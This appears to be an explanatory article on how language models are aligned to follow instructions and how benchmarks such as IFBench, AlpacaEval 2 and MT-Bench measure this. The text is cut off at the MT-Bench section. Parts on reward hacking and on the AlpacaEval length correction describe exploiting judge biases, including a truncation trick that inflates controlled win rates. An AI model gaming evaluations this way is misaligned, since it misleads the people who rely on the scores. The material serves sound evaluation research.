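# Instruction following as a distinct ability of language models, and how it is measured

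## What following an instruction means

Instruction following is the ability of a language model to do what a user asks, in the way the user asks for it. Language models are the programs that write the replies in assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many requests to them include conditions. A user might ask for a summary in three sentences, or a product description that fits a field of 200 characters. A description can be true, well written and helpful but still run to 260 characters, and the field will then cut it off. Researchers therefore measure how well models meet such conditions separately from how good their answers are in general.

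### From base model to aligned model

Every assistant begins as a base model, a model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the web, repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to whatever piece came next. Nothing in this procedure favours true statements over false ones, or answers over other kinds of text. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) gives the example of a good textbook that prints a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake. A base model given a similar question may produce a wrong answer and then explain why it is wrong, which is a good continuation by the standard of its training.

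A base model continues a prompt instead of answering it, as Verma (2026) explains in *What Broke & Why*. In Verma's example, the question "What is the capital of France?" may bring back questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives a real case. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3, the company's base model of the time, produced four more requests of the same form, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model guesses at the pattern the text would follow on a random web page. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) compares the base and assistant versions of a small Ministral model and shows that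 the base version still treated the instruction as text to complete.

An aligned model is a base model that developers have trained further so that it responds to requests. Developers usually start by having people or other models write good responses to a wide range of requests. They then train the base model on these pairs, still by predicting the next piece of text. Chan and colleagues note that each training text now consists of an instruction and a response, separated by special markers, and that only errors on the response count. Because a good answer always follows the marker that opens the assistant's part, after enough examples an answer becomes the most probable text to come next.

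Examples show the model how to respond, but they carry no information about which of two decent responses people would rather have. For that, developers collect preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they did it for InstructGPT, which OpenAI made out of GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, trained GPT-3 on example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and then had the contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. From the rankings they trained a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer A a score r(A). They fitted the scores so that

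P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has about a 95% chance. In the last step, the model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm raised the probability of answers that scored well. The researchers also subtracted from the score a penalty that grew as the model drifted from its example-trained version, since a model that drifts too far can produce answers that the reward model overrates.

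Current recipes keep this outline and add to it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with fully public training data. These models learn from example answers, then from preference pairs (without a separate reward model), and then through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer and the result is the reward. The later part of their base training also included some instruction data. So the border between base and aligned models is less sharp than in 2022, and a recent base model may have had some practice at answering.

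People strongly prefer the answers of aligned models to those of base models. But Ouyang and colleagues claim only that their training aligns the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves. They explicitly decline to call these preferences "human values".

### What a prompt asks for

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, divide a user's prompt into a request, which specifies the task, and constraints, which are conditions that the response must satisfy. Take this prompt:

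> Explain why teenagers need more sleep, in at most 60 words, without the word "brain", for a ten-year-old.

The request is to explain why teenagers need more sleep. The 60-word limit, the ban on the word "brain" and the intended reader, a ten-year-old, are constraints. *XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test of instruction following in six languages, sorts constraints into content, style, situation, format and numerical ones. Under that scheme, the word limit is numerical and the ban on "brain" concerns content. Writing for a ten-year-old is probably closest to a style constraint, since it calls for short sentences and familiar words.

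An answer can do the task, meet the constraints or please the reader without doing the other two. Labelers for Ouyang and colleagues recorded these three things separately. They marked yes or no for whether the answer failed to follow the correct instruction or task and whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction, and they rated its overall quality from 1 to 7.

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as "instruction following". *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) defines an instruction as a task description x and a set of constraints C = {c₁, …, cₙ}, and an output follows the instruction if it meets every constraint in C. Read literally, that definition doesn't require the output to address the task in x. Yoon and colleagues also require the answer to respond to the request with something of substance. Their definition is closer to what a user means by the phrase, but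 it is harder to measure.

Four invented answers to the sleep prompt show why the choice of definition matters. The first is a compliant explanation, 52 words long:

> Teenagers need more sleep than adults because they are still growing, and bodies do a lot of growing and repairing during sleep. Their body clock also runs late, which makes them sleepy later at night. But school starts early, so many of them wake up before they have had enough sleep.

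An overlong explanation covers the same ground in 95 words:

> Teenagers need more sleep than adults because they are still growing. While you sleep, your body makes the stuff that helps bones and muscles get bigger, and it mends little bumps and scrapes from the day. Sleep also helps you remember what you learned at school. In the teenage years the body clock shifts, so teenagers feel wide awake when younger children are already yawning. Then the alarm rings early for school, so they lose the last part of their night and look tired at breakfast!

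An empty answer keeps to every constraint in 13 words and explains nothing:

> Teenagers need more sleep because sleep is very important for teenagers. Sleep well!

And a base model might continue the prompt with more prompts, here in 36 words:

> Explain why cats sleep all day, in at most 50 words, for a small child. Explain why we dream, in at most 80 words, without the word "night". Explain why adults drink coffee, in one sentence.

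### Verifiers, judge models and rubrics

A verifier is a small program that returns 1 if an answer meets a constraint and 0 if it doesn't. For the word limit, it splits the answer at the spaces, counts the parts and compares the count with 60. For the banned word, it searches the text for "brain". *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents a test built entirely from constraints of this type, including maximum word counts and forbidden words. The programmer must still decide whether "brainy" breaks the ban and whether "ten-year-old" is one word or three. The same rules then apply to every answer from every model, and each check takes almost no computation.

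It is harder to check whether a ten-year-old would understand the answer, because the standard is unclear. Zhou and colleagues note the same problem with the instruction "write with a funny tone." In such cases researchers use human judges or, far more cheaply, a judge model, which is a language model that scores answers or chooses between them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three methods. The judge can pick the better of two answers, give a single answer a number, or answer yes or no on each of several criteria. With the sleep prompt, a researcher could ask the judge which of two explanations is better, ask for a mark out of ten, or ask only whether a ten-year-old could follow the text. Narrower questions make the verdict easier to interpret, but the judge can still get it wrong.

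A list of such criteria is a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) defines it as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output, each of which an evaluator can apply independently and with reproducible results. A rubric for the sleep prompt might read:

1. Does the answer give at least one real reason why teenagers need more sleep?
2. Is it at most 60 words long?
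3. Does it avoid the word "brain"?
4. Could a ten-year-old follow it?

Verifiers can answer questions 2 and 3, but questions 1 and 4 need a judge model. *Replay Failures as Successes* describes the same split, with rule-based verifiers for "hard" constraints such as length and format and a judge model for "soft" ones such as style. Question 1 is about the request itself, so a rubric made only from the constraints would omit it.

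The table shows how the four answers do on these tests. The verifier results come from counting. The judge model entries are what a careful reader would expect, and a real judge could give different results.

| Answer | Verifier: at most 60 words | Verifier: no "brain" | Judge: explains why | Judge: suits a ten-year-old | Judge: which answer would a user prefer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant explanation | pass | pass | yes | yes | strong candidate |
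| Overlong explanation | fail | pass | yes | yes | strong candidate, unless the judge weighs the limit heavily |
| Empty answer | pass | pass | no | yes | weak |
| Base-model continuation | pass | pass | no | no | weakest |

The verifiers pass the base-model continuation, which is not an answer at all, and fail the overlong explanation, which many parents would be happy to read aloud. A judge that simply picks the nicer text makes the opposite error and may well rank the overlong explanation first. Only the full rubric singles out the compliant explanation, but half of its questions depend on a judge model's opinion.

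### Knowledge, helpfulness and refusal

A model needs knowledge to say anything true about sleep, and it gets most of that knowledge from base training. OpenAI suggested in 2022 that aligning GPT-3 "unlocks" abilities it already had, since the extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data originally used. Later results on mathematics fit this for large models. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the base version of DeepSeek V3.1 solved 97.1% of a set of school maths problems within 20 attempts, while the aligned version solved 95.8%. The prompts included eight worked examples, which show a base model the pattern to continue. Small models are an exception. On a harder set, alignment raised the score of a LLaMA 3 model with three billion parameters from 29.0% to 67.2%.

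General helpfulness is broader than instruction following because it includes meeting wishes the user never states, such as the wish for a true answer. An explanation that runs over the requested length can still help a child with a minute to spare, but it breaks the instruction.

Refusing harmful requests is a matter of which instructions a model should follow. OpenAI warned in 2022 that training models to follow instructions could make them easier to misuse. Its later Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, includes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply. The sleep prompt is a legitimate instruction, so anything that goes wrong in answering it is a failure to follow instructions.

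### The question once every model is aligned

When OpenAI released InstructGPT, the useful comparison was between a base model and its aligned version. Nearly every model now used as an assistant has been aligned, so that comparison no longer helps people choose between them. The question now is how aligned models differ in their ability to do exactly what the user asked.

A model's general ability does not obviously determine how well it follows instructions. Ettinger and colleagues compared several aligned models, including three with 32 billion parameters: their own Olmo 3.1 Think, Qwen 3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The three scored 86.4, 88.8 and 88.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, but 68.1, 37.3 and 23.8 on IFBench, where verifiers check constraints attached to ordinary requests. Some of the IFBench gap may come from practice, since Olmo 3's reinforcement learning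 included tasks with constraints that a program checks, as Yoon and colleagues point out. A model that has practised on word counts may keep to 60 words more reliably and still write something too difficult for a ten-year-old.

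## Why aligned models answer requests better than the models they are built from

Most people prefer an aligned model's answers even when the base model is far larger. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers compare models' answers to prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labelers compared each model's answers with those of the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned only on example answers. The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did better on this measure than the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When labelers compared the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT directly with the original GPT-3, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time.

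A better prompt for GPT-3 reduces InstructGPT's lead. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before a request so that GPT-3 would treat it as something to answer. When GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time, compared with 85% without them. The test prompts came from people using early InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results hardly changed when the researchers used prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

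Labelers also rated InstructGPT higher than GPT-3 on attempting the right task and, separately, on following explicit constraints, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." Some of the improvement on constraints must come from answering the request at all. If a base model replies to a request with four more requests, their length doesn't matter. The published ratings don't separate the two effects, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is specific to constraints.

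Knowledge explains little of the difference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared Meta's LLaMA base models with two families of aligned models made from them, Alpaca and Vicuna. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 example answers, and Vicuna on conversations users shared online. The table gives their scores on the MMLU knowledge exam and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers to open questions out of ten. Tokens are the pieces of text, often whole words, that a model reads and writes.

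| Model | Tokens of extra training | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-7B, selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| Vicuna-13B, all conversations | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |

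Alpaca-13B scores about one point higher than LLaMA-13B on MMLU, a test of knowledge, but almost 75% higher on MT-Bench. LLaMA-13B scores 12 points higher than the smaller LLaMA on MMLU but slightly lower on MT-Bench. Enough extra training can add knowledge. Vicuna-7B gained about ten points on MMLU when its training data grew from 3,000 conversations to the full set, though its MT-Bench score barely changed. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on statistics of the US population, such as rates of diabetes by age, and similarly found that instruction tuning made no substantial difference to the scores.

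Zheng and colleagues print an exchange in which LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B both correctly replied that the money supply rises when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. When asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA repeated phrases about the money supply and the discount rate, while Vicuna wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred Vicuna's answer as relevant and accurate. Vicuna did answer the request much better, but its paragraph on interest rates gets the effect backwards, since bond purchases normally push rates down.

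### The base model continues the text

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that, besides adding questions of their own, base models may repeat the request, supply background, or answer in a form that people dislike. This could mean either that a base model has never learned which answers belong to which requests, or that it has learned this but some other continuation is more probable.

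Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found a way to tell these apart. They took an instruction x with its proper response y, and a response y′ that belonged to some other instruction. Then they checked whether

p(y | x) > p(y′ | x),

that is, whether the model gives the proper response a higher probability than the stray one. The base model Llama-2-7B passed for 80.4% of the pairs, and its instruction-tuned version for 77.4%. So the base model was at least as good at matching answers to instructions. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of one in a million and a stray answer one in a billion. It passes the test, but if another quiz question has a probability of one in a thousand, a user will almost never see the answer.

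### Training supplies a form and a place to stop

If a pretrained model already matches answers to requests, training may only need to make answers in general more probable. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B on about a thousand responses with the instructions deleted. Ordinary instruction tuning raises p(y | x), the probability of a response given its instruction, while their version raised only p(y), the probability of the response alone. A judge model then compared the model's answers with those of a normally tuned model, with a correction for answer length. Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of comparisons before any tuning and 43.3% after training on responses alone, where 50% would mean equal quality.

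Training doesn't have to include the kind of response a user asks for. Models trained on one narrow task could still write recipes or biographies on request, and a version trained only to write poems from their titles won 22.9% of its comparisons. Training on chess games didn't help, and that version won 2.1%.

The researchers then replaced training with three handwritten rules. One slowly raised the probability of ending the answer, one penalised repeated tokens, and one changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. At each step they multiplied the base model's probabilities by those of the rules. The combination won 24.4% of comparisons with the tuned model, ten times the base model's share.

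None of these rules depends on the instruction, so a rule that makes answers end can't make one end within 60 words because the user asked for that. A large part of the early gain from alignment may come from changes like these, which don't depend on the instruction. To check that the base model had not already been trained on instructions, Hewitt and colleagues repeated the main experiments with OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included such data, and reached similar conclusions.

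How well a model answers also depends on how its text is generated. A program usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 at temperature zero with a penalty on repetition. It scored 6.61 on the opening questions of MT-Bench with no examples in its prompt, and three worked examples raised the score only to 7.00. The aligned version did about equally well at every setting they tried, so one benefit of alignment is that good answers no longer depend on careful sampling. A base model's poor score may therefore partly reflect the settings used.

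### Preferences select among available answers

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for comparing methods that learn from human feedback, shows most of the improvement coming from training on example answers. With human judges, the LLaMA base model had a win rate of 7% against a fixed baseline. Training on example answers raised this to 44%, and reinforcement learning from preferences with PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, raised it to 55%.

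A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, came close to PPO and beat every other preference method in the comparison. The example-trained model writes n answers, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The example-trained model doesn't change, so it could already give every winning answer. Even if only one answer in ten is good, the chance of at least one good answer among 16 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, so a reward model that can recognise good answers will usually have one to pick.

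PPO changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but its drift penalty makes the result resemble selection too. Let β be the strength of the penalty. Leaving aside an extra term that Ouyang and colleagues added to protect older abilities, the model that maximises their objective gives each answer the probability

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

where r is the reward model's score. Take two possible answers with old probabilities of 90% and 10%, and let the rarer one score three points higher. With β = 1, its new probability is about 69%. An answer with an old probability of zero stays at zero.

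Real training only approximates this formula, and it can reinforce only the answers that come up during training. Still, "selection" can change a model's behavior a lot. If a model used to solve a problem once in a thousand attempts and now solves it every time, a user will reasonably say that it has learned to solve the problem.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and capabilities from base training, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

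"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" trained a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without any preference data. Three quarters of the examples came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote 200 more in a uniform style and took the last 50 from an existing collection of tasks. A special token marked the end of each turn, so the model also learned when to stop. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers found LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences, in 65%.

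These figures include ties, so GPT-4 won 57% of its comparisons outright. The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's answers closely and judged that 44 met the requirements of the prompt. That is impressive for a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples, but it still failed on 12% of the prompts, which the researchers had not designed to be strict.

The hypothesis claims that knowledge comes mostly from base training and that alignment teaches only format. The first claim is well supported by evidence that includes the MMLU scores. The second goes further, and researchers have tested it in several ways.

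Lin and colleagues compared an aligned model, Llama-2-chat, with its base model token by token. Llama-2-chat wrote each answer by always taking its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and noted where it ranked the token Llama-2-chat had chosen. Over 1,000 examples, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and warnings. The models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it continued.

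This is good evidence that the facts in an answer come from the base model. It is weaker evidence that the differences are unimportant, because the base model was always given the aligned model's own words to continue from. After an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", the base model only has to continue an answer that has already begun. A single differing token can also matter a great deal. If 8% of tokens differ, a 200-token answer contains 16 of them, and one may be the token that ends the answer, which determines whether it stays within a 60-word limit.

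The same researchers then tried replacing the training with a prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a good assistant and three example answers in front of every request, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. With this prompt, the base Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its official aligned version, and the base Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74, against 4.67. Llama-2-7B scored below its aligned version, at 4.33 against 4.47. None of the six scales measures whether an answer kept to a limit stated in the request.

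Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on MT-Bench with more models, and the prompt did much worse. Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 with URIAL, while its aligned version scored 8.74. The base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use, scored 6.50 with URIAL, while the aligned GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 8.99. Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral-7B, the models on which URIAL had done best, were the exceptions.

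Base models scored worst in the second turn, where the user follows up on the first answer. GPT-4's base version scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the aligned version stayed around 9. Some follow-ups add a constraint, such as starting every sentence of the rewritten answer with the letter A. URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups, which explains part of the drop. Adding two-turn conversations to the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below its aligned version. Adding more single-turn examples also helped, but scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

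Zhao and colleagues also trained and prompted models with the same examples, to check whether the aligned models did better only because they had better data. With good examples, the two methods performed almost equally on first turns, but training was clearly better on second turns. So a prompt can show a base model what an answer looks like, but training carries over better to situations the examples don't cover.

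### Trying to isolate the superficial part

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by a final matrix, W, to score every possible next token. The researchers froze the base model and trained only a correction to W to reproduce the aligned model's probabilities. The correction can make one token more likely than another in a given context, but it can't change how the model combines information from earlier in the text.

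With this correction, Llama-2 models achieved the full gain from alignment on tests of toxic and harmful output. On average, they recovered 58% of the gain on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 78% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers. The 13-billion-parameter model rose from 6.6% to 22.6% on GSM8K, compared with 32.4% for the aligned version.

In a problem about a bakery, correcting the format alone fixed most of the base model's solution, but not the addition. The base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored how many dozens the customer had bought. The corrected model set the problem out properly and found the right cost for each item, $204, $160 and $330, but gave the total as $894. The aligned model gave the correct total, $694.

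It isn't obvious that "superficial" should mean "in the last layer", as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object. They suggest measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. For a model with weights θ and a task T with a target score δ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

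Nobody can compute this length exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. A program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or new weights, so the measure covers LIMA, URIAL and the method of Chen and colleagues. The last-layer method does badly by this measure because it needs long programs and reaches low scores.

Adapting the base version of Olmo 3 32B with a program of just 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought it to 72.2% on GSM8K. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 25 million bits, or three megabytes, to reach 68.5% on IFEval, the 2023 test built from constraints that software can check. That was five times what it needed for its best GSM8K score. After the developers' own alignment training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference on either test.

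Alignment makes the model's abilities far easier to reach, roughly as the hypothesis predicts. It also seems to add to them. The researchers' best IFEval score for SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, was 49.6% with the base version and 70.5% with the aligned one. Practice may explain part of this gap, because the developers of both models had used training data for GSM8K and IFEval in their alignment training.

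The amount of training needed also depends on the task. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared 1,000 of LIMA's general examples with 1,000 maths problems as training data. The maths problems gave much better results on maths, which is hard to explain if a model only needs to learn the style of an assistant. On balance, the evidence supports the weaker form of the hypothesis, that alignment mostly draws on what the model learned in base training. But the claim that alignment teaches "mostly format" fits polite, well-organised answers better than it fits doing sums or keeping to a word limit.

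### When the instructions hardly matter, and when base models win

A model can improve on an instruction-following test without using much of the instruction. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a small model, T5, on hundreds of language tasks, each with a written description. For some versions, they cut the descriptions down to a list of permitted answers, or removed them for tasks with free-text answers. These versions did almost as well on new tasks as the version trained on full descriptions. Worked examples with wrong answers also did little harm, as long as each task had no more than about 50 training items.

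The model improved mostly because it learned the answer format. Before training, 27% of its answers to classification tasks were among the permitted labels. After training on one item per task, 97% were. Accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%, but a program that picked a permitted label at random scored 42.6%.

Alpaca relied more on the task descriptions. When Kung and Peng removed them at test time, its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8. They didn't test any model above seven billion parameters or any trained on human preferences, so the result doesn't directly apply to current assistants. It does show that a large gain over an untrained model can come from learning what answers look like.

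Base models do better in some settings. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* reports that on GSM8K, without worked examples in the prompt, the aligned Llama3-70B scored 32.67 percentage points below its base version. The gap was 31.2 points for Kimi-K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. With eight worked examples, the gap for Llama3-70B shrank to about four points.

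The comparison that produced these drops favoured the base models. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct, whereas a user normally sees one attempt. The researchers also forced the base models' attempts to begin with different tokens, but sampled the aligned models repeatedly without this constraint. Twenty different openings probably give a better chance of one correct solution than twenty similar ones. The choice of grading program also affects the results, at least on a harder test called Math-500, where switching programs cut the lead of Qwen3-14B's base version from 10.8 points to 0.8. The results suggest that large base models can already solve these problems, but not that a single answer from one would be better than an aligned model's.

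Alignment makes models better at answering requests, but worse at some things that people don't ask of an assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted human behaviour better than their aligned versions in almost every direct comparison.

### What a comparison with the base model can establish

An aligned model and its base version share the same design and base training. If one does better than the other on the same prompts, with suitable sampling settings for each, the extra training is the likely cause. The comparison can show that alignment made answers more useful, or that it damaged some ability. With the right controls, such as a good prompt for the base model, it can also show how much of the gain could have come from a change of format alone.

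Win rate against a base model is a poor way to compare two aligned models. Both have learned to answer and to stop, so both will beat almost any base model. In the formula for preferences that Ouyang and colleagues used, a model whose answers score four points higher than the base model's wins 98.2% of comparisons, and one whose answers score five points higher wins 99.3%. The two win rates are nearly the same, although people would choose the second model over the first 73% of the time.

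Even a precise win rate wouldn't show which of the two models keeps to a 60-word limit. A model might be preferred because it explains things more clearly or because it follows limits more closely, and a preference for the whole answer doesn't separate these reasons. To find out which model keeps to the limit, a researcher has to give both the same requests with the same limit and count the words.

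## What AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench measure

AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, two well-known benchmarks for aligned models, use GPT-4 to judge the overall quality of each answer. Neither uses a program to check word counts or other constraints. Researchers often describe both as tests of instruction following, and Zheng and colleagues write that MT-Bench evaluates "multi-turn conversational and instruction-following ability". But keeping to a 60-word limit improves an answer's score only if GPT-4 takes the limit into account.

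### A win rate against GPT-4 Turbo

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, which its developers chose to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca. They range from brainstorming and creative writing to maths. The model under test answers each instruction, and so does a fixed baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It compares the two answers, in random order, and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the win rate of a model m over the baseline b as

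win rate(m, b) = 100 · average over all x of f(z_m, z_b, x),

where x is an instruction, z_m and z_b are the two answers, and f is the judge's probability. If the judge gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions, the win rate would be 60%. Exchanging the two models would make it 40%, and a model compared with itself gets 50%.

The developers built AlpacaEval for their own work on Alpaca. They randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length or style, because the people in their data had preferences similar to the judge's. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, systems could exploit the judge's preferences in ways that would probably not have worked on people, as Dubois and colleagues describe.

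### Taking length out of the win rate

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would be if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. Nobody can observe that directly, so they estimate it. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers m) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_{m,b} · tanh( (len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

The logistic function, logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), is the same curve that turned differences in reward into probabilities for InstructGPT. Inside the brackets are three terms:

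- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
- The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is. The regression divides the difference by its standard deviation s, and the tanh function squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. The coefficient φ gives the strength of the effect for this pair of models.
- The instruction term allows for prompts of different difficulty. γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how strongly it affects this model's chances.

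Because of the tanh, extra length helps less and less. With φ = 0.8, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a length term of 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. At three standard deviations, the term rises only to 0.80.

The length-controlled win rate comes from deleting the length term and averaging what is left:

controlled win rate(m, b) = 100 · average over all x of logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

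A hypothetical model might have a model term of −0.4, a length term of +0.61 and an instruction term of 0. These add up to 0.21, and logistic(0.21) is 0.55, so the model's raw win rate is 55% and it seems to beat GPT-4 Turbo. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the length-controlled win rate is 40%, so the model's apparent lead came from the judge's preference for its longer answers.

The researchers estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, using all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model never changes an old score. With 120 models, they estimate 1,165 coefficients from 96,600 verdicts.

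A developer could try to cheat the correction by cutting a model's answers to a few characters wherever they are poor, and leaving them alone wherever they are good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributes the losses to short length and predicts that the cut answers would win at full length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the controlled rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first. This lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw rate. A simpler correction, which averages the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's with the win rate where it is shorter, did far worse, with the same trick adding 40.8 points.

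### Asking for brevity and asking for detail

To test how much length alone could change the scores, Dubois and colleagues added a sentence to the prompts of several models. One version asked for answers as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information, and another asked for as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates in per cent.

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, controlled | No addition, raw | No addition, controlled | Detailed, raw | Detailed, controlled |
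|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

On the raw measure, GPT-4 Turbo scored lower when asked to be brief than Mixtral and Claude 2.1 did when asked for detail. Length control restores the expected order and narrows the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores from about 41 points to about 10. It works less well for the older GPT-4, whose controlled score still moved by 12 points. Some of the remaining difference may be fair, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

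Raw win rates can penalize a model for following instructions, which is a worse problem than noise. GPT-4 Turbo lost 27 points when it followed a request to be brief. The request isn't one of the 805 instructions, so a model gets no credit for obeying it, and one that wrote at its usual length would have kept its usual score.

The correction also changed the March 2024 leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, gained 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, an open model whose answers were about a quarter longer than the baseline's, lost eight places. Its win rate had been more than twice GPT-4's, at 33.2%, and fell to 29.7%, about the same as GPT-4's corrected rate. Dubois and colleagues suspect that developers of open models had been exploiting the length bias. These results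 are consistent with that but don't prove it.

Dubois and colleagues' main evidence that the controlled scores are better comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Length control raised the correlation between the two leaderboards' rankings from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With so few models, the increase could still be luck, and its p-value of 0.07 is just above the customary threshold of 0.05. Chatbot Arena is also itself a record of preferences. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" because its voters may attend more to surface features than to things that are hard to check, such as facts. The correlation of 0.98 means that AlpacaEval 2 predicts very well which models people on that site will vote for, but it doesn't show whether those models keep to word limits.

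### Marks out of ten on MT-Bench

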